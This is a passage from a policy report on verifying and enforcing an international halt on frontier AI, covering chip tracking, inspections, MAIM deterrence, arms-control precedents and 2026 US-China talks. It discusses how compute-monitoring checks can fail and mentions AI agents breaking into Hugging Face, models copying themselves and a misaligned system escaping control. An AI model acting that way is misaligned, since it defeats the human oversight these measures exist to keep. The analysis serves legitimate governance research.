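For known AI companies, Scher favours automatic checks. A program could read all new code and show inspectors only suspicious findings, such as a new training algorithm. Companies could register their research plans in advance, and inspectors could work on site full time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could also test the companies' models for improvements that nobody can explain. These checks would be more intrusive than visiting a data centre, and Scher warns that governments could misuse some of them to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

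Checks do not need to catch every violator if the law deters most people. Scher guesses informally that a criminal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Better algorithms now cut the required computation 100-fold in about four years. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, the same reduction would take more than 40 years. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the most determined and talented researchers would not be the first to leave.

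That reasoning also assumes that people do the research. The threat of prison does not deter AI systems, and a group with a capable model would need few human experts who might reveal the project. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem. However, inspectors can monitor every word an AI system produces on a declared chip, though it would be unacceptable to monitor human researchers that closely.

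### How many years would it take to prepare?

Some methods are ready, and the rest are at very different stages. The table gives a rough assessment against a determined state.

| Method | Ready? | What the inspecting state learns |
|---|---|---|
| Factory inspections | Now | Production figures and customers |
| Chip register with spot checks | Within a year | How much computing power a country has, and where |
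| Secure location signals from chips | At least two years | Approximate location |
| Satellite images | Now, for sites above about 10 MW | Only what is visible from above |
| Electricity records | Now, if the host country shares them | Patterns of industrial activity |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Now | Layout and equipment |
| Switching chips off | Now | Almost nothing |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Fairly soon | Very little |
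| Recording network traffic and rerunning samples | Needs development and testing | Only the agreed answer, if it works |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Two to three years | Only the agreed facts, if it works |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Now | Potentially a great deal |
| Automatic review of research code | Needs development | Suspicious findings |

In 2025, Harack and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) concluded that simple facts, such as how much computing power a developer has and how it divides that power between training and inference, could be verified sooner, either immediately or in the near future. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)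 calls the technology feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

Cankaya aims for a system that engineers could install much sooner, within weeks or months, because it uses parts already on sale. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which describes a similar device, estimates that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. These figures are compatible with Harack and colleagues' figure of a few years, because engineers can often build one device quickly, but two rival states would want to see it withstand expert attack and then work across millions of chips.

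The first field tests are under way. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot system that records network traffic and reruns samples on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Another company, Lucid Computing, is fitting verification equipment to 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute in Europe, which will continue to do ordinary work. The equipment has to establish where the chips are, what they are being used for and which model they are running. The institute will choose how to attack the equipment, without showing Lucid the plan, and will publish the results even if the equipment fails.

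Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* allows 18 months for this and says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". One of its targets is to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. That would be impressive for 16 chips, but at a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% error equals the work of 10,000 chips, which could reach MIRI's limit in three days. Larger sites will therefore need much greater precision or several independent checks. Lucid describes the step from two servers to 100,000 chips as unsolved.

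A halt could begin before better verification is ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the LessWrong user David (in Somerville) writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would let the data centres switch back on. Without it, much of the burden of a halt would fall on hospitals, programmers and everyone else who uses existing models, and governments would find a treaty harder to accept.

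Little work has been done so far on verifying compliance with an AI treaty. After a meeting of specialists, Cankaya wrote in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the field was short of people and money, and that almost nobody in mainland China was working on it. Chinese and Western researchers have since co-written *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They recommend research that both countries can trust, and acknowledge that nobody has yet found practical arrangements that both would accept.

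*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) urges governments to begin the technical preparations now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange of verification experts. Such preparations can take years. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but could not agree on how to measure them. In 1988 each side's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect two years later.

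## What happens if a state cheats or stays out?

Once inspectors report a violation, only governments can stop it. The MIRI draft gives them responses ranging from refusing to sell chips to bombing a data centre. Measures that could stop a small country would be either weak or extremely dangerous if used against the United States or China.

### From withholding chips to air strikes

The mildest measure against states that never join is to withhold AI chips and the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues would still let these states rent chips in monitored data centres abroad, though members could end this access too. A government that only wants a chatbot for its schools would therefore lose little by staying out, but one that wants its own large data centres would lose a lot unless it can make the chips itself.

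A member suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then called for an inspection, the member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council could demand extra monitoring, make the member give up chips, or call for sanctions.

Sanctions often fail. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) judged them at least partly successful in 34% of 204 cases. North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions that began in 2006. A government that expected superintelligence to make its country rich and invulnerable would have even less reason to give in.

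As a last resort, the draft lets members sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Yudkowsky called for something similar in 2023, writing that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). Under the draft, the attacker would have to publish its reasons and say what would end the attack. It could not annex territory or overthrow the government, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

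The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. States outside the treaty would never have accepted a wider definition.

Force can also fail. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and Iraq then expanded its nuclear weapons work in secret. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran's nuclear programme continued, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Large data centres are easier to hit than underground centrifuges, but a strike that destroys the chips may miss a copy of the model stored elsewhere.

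The procedure has a large gap in the cases that matter most, because the United States or China could veto a finding against itself, or even a surprise inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to act alone, and its most credible threat would be to leave the treaty and resume the AI race.

Any member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A superpower set on building superintelligence would probably refuse. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips. A switch would be quicker than an air strike and would kill nobody directly. But a government could also use it in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan, and a hacker might gain control of it.

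### How long would other states have to react?

Breakout time is how long a state that abandons an agreement would need to build what the agreement forbids. It has to be longer than other states need to notice, decide on a response and carry it out. The limits in the 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, measured as the time needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran then exceeded the limits, and by 2024 American officials estimated the breakout time at a week or two.

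For AI, breakout time depends heavily on how many chips a state still has. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that all the chips can work on one training run. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would need, so the last column uses 100 times the amount used to train Grok 4 as a stand-in.

| H100s available | Time to match Grok 4's training | Time for 100 times as much |
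|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 months | 40 years |
| 1 million | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 10 million | 1½ days | 5 months |

The draft's steps from complaint to inspection could take six days, even if the council decided instantly. That might be quick enough to catch a state with a million chips, but not one with ten million that only needed to match Grok 4. Better algorithms would shorten all the training times in the table. If a state had secretly made training 20 times as efficient, four years would become ten weeks.

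If members dismantled the chips and the factories instead, Scher and colleagues think breakout might take a decade or more. That would allow years of diplomacy before anyone considered force. With the chips in place, leaders might have only weeks to decide whether to attack. The draft's optional cap on chip production is a compromise: breakout time would shrink more slowly, but existing chips would stay in place.

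### What earlier agreements achieved

Governments have tried to control dangerous technologies before, with very different results. The dates in the table are when each treaty took effect, except for the Baruch Plan, which never did.

| Agreement | What it required | How states checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | International control of all dangerous nuclear work | Inspectors from a new authority | The Soviet Union rejected it and tested a bomb in 1949 |
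| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | All members except five give up nuclear weapons | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency | Nearly every state joined; four others have the bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | No biological weapons | No inspectors | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol (1989) | Phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | National reports and measurements of the air | Members phased out almost all of them |
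| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Destroy chemical weapons and make no more | Declarations and inspections | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria cheated |

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented his plan to the United Nations when only the United States had atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled nuclear materials from the mine onward, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto.

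MIRI's draft avoids both objections, because the United States and China would stop together and each would have a veto. But the veto would also prevent the council from punishing either of them. Negotiators would again face Baruch's choice between rules that a great power will accept and rules that can be enforced against it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably done much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s, and today nine have them. American and Soviet protection of their allies also helped. For the treaty's first two decades, inspectors looked mostly at sites that governments had declared, and Iraq, a member, hid a weapons programme until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors have since gained wider access in states that agree to it.

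The Soviet biological programme is the most worrying precedent for a ban on AI research. It employed tens of thousands of people in what looked like civilian laboratories and factories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect.

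Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors established that its forces later used chemical weapons again, but Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council, and powerful states did not agree on a serious punishment. In 2021 the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

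### Is AI more like ozone or anthrax?

The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because a few companies made most of the chemicals it regulated. A few companies also make most AI chips, but algorithms lack this advantage because a new idea can spread in a single file.

Cheating is also easier to detect when it requires visible facilities. The largest data centres are easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, but a small research group is harder to find than either. Scientists can also detect violations of the ozone treaty by measuring banned chemicals in the atmosphere, but AI training leaves no comparable trace. In 2018, scientists noticed unexpected emissions of one banned chemical, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell.

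The chemical industry could also replace the banned substances, so people kept their refrigerators. Existing models and narrow AI could provide only some of the benefits lost in a halt, and they would not satisfy a government that wants AI for military dominance. Chemical and biological weapons were easier to give up because many generals had doubted that they were very useful.

The protocol also made joining worthwhile. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders and paid poorer members to switch away from them. MIRI's draft copies the trade restriction by allowing chip sales only to members, but is vaguer about payments to poorer members.

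In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would reveal military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware. That could make arms control easier, but it would do little to prevent a takeover, because a civilian system could also escape control.

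These comparisons are more useful for designing a treaty than for predicting whether it would work. There are only a few cases, and governments are more likely to ban things they can do without, so the successes may make treaties look more powerful than they are. An AI treaty would also have to meet a higher standard. People can call the Non-Proliferation Treaty a success even though four states outside it have nuclear weapons, but a single misaligned superintelligence could be enough for a takeover.

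### Deterrence without a treaty

States might also hold one another back without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain complete dominance, and that the rival, expecting this, would be less likely to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

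A state trying to stop a rival's AI project would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. To reduce the risk of a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues propose putting data centres far from cities and giving rivals joint control of off-switches.

Nuclear deterrence works differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large the prize must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

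V = (I + (1 − π) × D)/π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the strike. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 10%, the prize must be worth at least 910. If D doubles, the figure rises to 1,810, so more destructive weapons give both sides more reason to wait. In an AI race, a state that waits could still be destroyed in a disaster caused by its rival. The paper therefore finds that a worse disaster gives neither side more reason to hold back. That finding assumes that waiting does not reduce the risk of disaster, which is too pessimistic if each extra racer adds to the risk. MAIM is meant to deter racing another way, by making a racer's project likely to fail.

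Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps, taking China as the state that threatens sabotage. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose its place as a great power if the United States builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that it will set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25% chance of working as described. They also imply about a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. Such a confrontation might not lead to war, but it could lead to a nuclear one.

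**War by mistake.** A state might attack because it misjudged what its rival was doing. Suppose one in 100 suspicious projects is a real attempt at dominance, and that spies recognise 90% of the real ones but wrongly raise the alarm over 5% of the others. About 85% of alarms would then be false. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever real attempts are rare. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the problem is larger than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. During a crisis, a government might also mistake an incident like the Hugging Face break-in for an attack by its rival.

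In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a race to superintelligence would create this danger anyway. They want states to reduce it by explaining in advance what would provoke them, responding in small steps and letting others verify what they are doing. Their reply is good if states would attack regardless, but weaker if adopting sabotage as a policy makes leaders readier to use it.

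Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose research carried out entirely by AI systems as the red line for AI. They add that vague threats can work too, since no rival has shut down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly what would bring retaliation. But AI companies are approaching fully automated research gradually. A rival could act too late if it waits until people are no longer involved, or attack a project that is still under control if it acts earlier.

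The threat of sabotage may not deter a state, because losing its project to sabotage would leave it roughly where it would have been had it stopped voluntarily. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would also have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore not want projects to have the strongest computer security. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal a model, or for a misaligned one to escape.

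Some researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, would rather make an attack seem unnecessary or pointless. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience, so that an attacker would gain little. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to dominate them. These measures might prevent a war, but they would not stop a resilient, well-meaning country from losing control of its own AI.

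MAIM and a treaty are more alike than they first appear. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a stable balance of threats would require each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence will lead to verified agreements. A treaty's main advantage is that a suspicious government could ask for an explanation and send inspectors before it had to choose between attacking and doing nothing.

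### When enforcement is the danger

The powers needed to stop superintelligence could also support a dictatorship. Governments would track researchers, decide which papers they may publish, and know where almost all large computers are. An official could call a political opponent's work dangerous AI research, and secrecy would make the accusation hard to challenge.

The draft also concentrates power in the United States and China, which could together change the treaty without other members' consent. A smaller country that broke the rules would risk sanctions or bombing, while these two could protect themselves with their council vetoes and nuclear weapons. Since the treaty has no end date, they could also keep other countries from developing advanced AI long after the original danger had passed.

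Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more. They think that if a company managed to build superintelligence that obeyed it, control might rest with one to ten people. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict some research and carry out extensive surveillance. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

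This reply is most convincing to people who think superintelligence can be made obedient. MIRI itself expects a race to end with AI in control rather than a human dictator. The comparison also leaves out paced development under democratic laws, which might concentrate power less than either an uncontrolled race or a strict halt.

The draft treaty could include better protections. Courts could review decisions about researchers, and other members could get a vote on amendments. The treaty could also expire unless members renewed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and members extended it indefinitely in 1995. An expiry date would make a permanent ban on technology less likely, but states might prepare to race as it approached.

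### What would other states want in return?

Countries without an AI industry matter because a company could evade the treaty by building a data centre in any country with enough electricity and smuggled chips. Many of these countries would give up little by joining, since they were never going to train frontier models. But they would have to pass laws, admit inspectors and accept rules written mainly by two superpowers.

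The draft offers members chips and access to AI for permitted uses, and the council's members would fund the treaty's regular budget. Miotti's 2023 treaty calls for members to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world, but sets no amount or deadline. Poorer states have reason to want firmer promises. The nuclear powers agreed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue disarmament, but more than 50 years later they still have thousands of warheads.

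The Montreal Protocol offers a better model. Developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals got ten extra years to comply, and a fund paid the extra cost of switching. The fund has approved more than $4 billion since 1991. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, that would buy about 130,000 H100 chips, not counting buildings and electricity.

Giving some countries extra years to comply with an AI treaty would be dangerous, because companies could move there. A fund would be easier to copy. It could pay for computing power, local-language versions of existing models, and the nurses and equipment needed to act on an AI's diagnosis. Members would also need a guarantee that the United States or China could not cut off these services during an unrelated dispute.

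Richer countries such as France, India and the Gulf states might care less about money than about influence. Some could build large AI projects of their own, so they would probably want seats on the council. But each new seat would come with a veto, making it harder for the council to act against a violator.

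## How far have governments gone towards an agreement?

No two governments have agreed to limit how capable AI may become, how large a training run may be or how fast AI may improve itself. Governments have taken other steps since 2023, but almost none are binding. They have issued a series of declarations and set up a scientific panel at the United Nations. In September 2026, the United States and China added a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents.

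### Four summits

The first international summit on AI safety took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting. The summit's most lasting result was the International AI Safety Report, which they commissioned.

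In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, made a more specific promise. Each would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. But each company also judges for itself whether it has reached its thresholds, and nobody can punish one that breaks its promise.

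Later summits moved away from the danger of losing control. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration that dealt mostly with spreading AI's benefits. The United States and China both endorsed it, but its commitments are voluntary.

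The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is meant to be legally binding. States that ratify it must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limit on AI capabilities and does not cover national defence. China has not signed it.

### The United Nations and the call for red lines

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises the evidence once a year without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is a forum for governments to talk, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither covers military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

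A scientific panel can help bring about a treaty, but the process may be slow. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and the first binding limits on countries' emissions took effect 15 years later, in 2005, whereas MIRI wants a halt within a year or so.

On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could impose a limit on AI only if both accepted it.

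In September 2025, more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures called for international "red lines" that AI must never cross. The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at the UN General Assembly, and ten Nobel laureates signed it. The signatories wanted governments to reach a clear and verifiable agreement, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not reached one.

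The signatories did not say exactly where the lines should be. Their suggestions included bans on AI that copies itself without permission and on using AI in nuclear warfare. The ban on self-copying would bear directly on takeover, because people can't easily switch off an agent that keeps spreading to new machines. The suggestions also covered social scoring and AI that impersonates people, which are different problems. Leaving the choice open made it easier to attract supporters, but governments would still have to agree on where the lines should be, which is the hardest part of the negotiation.

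The Trump administration rejected global rules within days. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. He has since taken the same position on talks with China.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the meeting led to no regular talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that delegations should pair senior officials with technical experts so that the next attempt doesn't stall too.

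That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement is still the clearest promise the two countries have made about AI, although neither can check whether the other is keeping it.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and a few days later China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would hold government talks on AI. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and welcomed a more pragmatic framework for discussing AI. American specialists were less sure, and DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the new channels uncertain.

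The talks began shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) reports "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" in the wider economic consultations. But Trump played down the chances of new rules, saying on the day of the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

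Late on 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

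The next day, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to other fears he considers hoaxes, including climate change, and said of working with China, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

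These statements are consistent with the agreement, because a country can report accidents without slowing down. But for now they rule out a bargain in which both countries restrain their AI development.

### What could an incident channel do?

The channel is mainly useful for preventing misunderstandings. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick message could explain what had happened and help both sides stop the agents. At talks before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

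The break-in at Hugging Face shows how late such a warning might come. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. If the target had been Chinese, the US government could not have warned Beijing any sooner. A channel between governments therefore depends on companies noticing incidents and reporting them quickly.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline in 1963, but a more useful precedent is their 1971 agreement, which listed events that each had to report. For example, each had to notify the other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and give advance notice of any test missile that would fly beyond its own borders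 towards the other country.

An AI version could require a warning when agents attack computers in the other country, when someone steals a frontier model's weights, or when a model copies itself to machines its developer does not control. It could also require advance notice of very large training runs. As of 17 November, however, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

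A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Officials who believe a rival is exploiting an incident may not want to talk about it.

### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In a speech nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

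In public remarks in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said that he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). These positions are compatible if he wants an arrangement with China but not one run by the United Nations. His stated interest in working with Xi was still a noticeable change from September, when he said that the leader in AI should not open up its technology.

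The most specific result came from Bessent, who said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The scope is unclear because he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. The broader version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the narrower one might not. "Involved" could also mean that a person approves every strike, or only that someone approved the operation at the start. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

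China's published account is broader and vaguer. According to the Xinhua report in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi refers to artificial intelligence and Trump to super intelligence, although the White House had announced in September that both leaders would use the American term.

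| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American term but still uses "artificial intelligence" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | Discuss risks and benefits, and avoid misunderstandings | Keep in touch with the United States, with the UN as the main channel |
| Result in Shenzhen | A person must be involved in military decisions, or at least major ones | The two countries should coordinate and keep AI under human control |
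| Global rules | Opposed | In favour, through the UN |

A promise about military decisions would help a little to prevent takeover, because AI that already controlled weapons would be harder to stop, but it would do nothing about a misaligned system in a civilian data centre. American officials will also find it hard to hold China to the promise if China does not recognise it in its own words.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mentions a separate session. The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the session, or officials may have met without announcing it. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which is consistent with either possibility.

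The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Xinhua reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries, and the plan could include AI. A wider G20 agreement looks less likely, because the United States has asked the group not to govern AI.

### Does China want a limit?

Chinese leaders talk about human control of AI more readily than Trump does. In mid-November an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival. *Qiushi* also publishes Xi's speeches, and its editors would be unlikely to print a warning the leadership considered foolish. The article suggests that officials can take the danger seriously in public, but it does not commit China to any policy.

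China's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words about human control in October 2023, so Xi's language is not a new concession either. A government safety framework published in September 2025 also discussed the risk of losing control of AI. This consistency is some evidence that China's concern is sincere, since China raised it before the 2026 summits. Chinese companies have kept building more capable models over the same period.

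China says it prefers rules made through the United Nations. On 28 September, a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether China was moving towards the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings between particular countries. Guo answered that the UN should remain the main channel for building a fair global system, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He also described talks with the United States as an important way to develop AI for everyone's benefit, National Business Daily reports in *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026).

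This creates a problem for a treaty like MIRI's. Joint control by the United States and China would suit an American government that dislikes the UN. But China presents itself as a champion of developing countries, and helping the United States control everyone else's AI would damage that claim. In July, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese leaders might accept American and Chinese control of inspections if the UN formally adopted the treaty and other countries shared the benefits.

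Analysts disagree about what China would accept. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and wants to combine narrow talks with maximum pressure through export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks and limit them to shared technical problems, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators portrayed the American request for talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the AI race.

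Keeping chips off the agenda would make a first conversation easier, because neither side would have to give up anything important. But if McGuire is right, talks without pressure will produce only statements.

China's economic plans give some reason to think it might accept a limit on frontier models. In August 2025 its government set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A halt that kept existing models available would not prevent that, but it could leave China permanently behind. No Chinese leader has publicly offered to stop frontier development if the United States does the same.

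One practical way to test China's intentions would be to ask for a small concession, such as advance notice of the next large training run or a visit by foreign inspectors to one data centre. The United States could offer the same. Neither government has publicly made such an offer, so outsiders have to judge their intentions mostly from their statements.

### Rules at home

Governments also have to control their own companies before they can promise anything to one another. On 29 September, three days after Trump ruled out slowing AI development, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January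 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Under these deadlines, companies must choose auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is an odd order. The accord is still useful. Auditors who learn how a frontier company works could later help check compliance with a treaty, and American negotiators will find it easier to ask for access to Chinese laboratories if outsiders can already enter American ones. But signing was voluntary, and the accord sets no limit on how capable models can be and no waiting period before companies use a new model for AI research.

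The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks to assess. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a model off the European market.

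For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the largest fine would be €900 million. That gives companies a real reason to comply, but the Act covers models offered in Europe. It was not designed to stop a company in California or Hangzhou from training a more capable model for its own use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model of that kind. China's 2023 rules on generative AI leave a similar gap, because they require safety assessments for services offered to the public but exempt models that companies develop and do not offer to the public.

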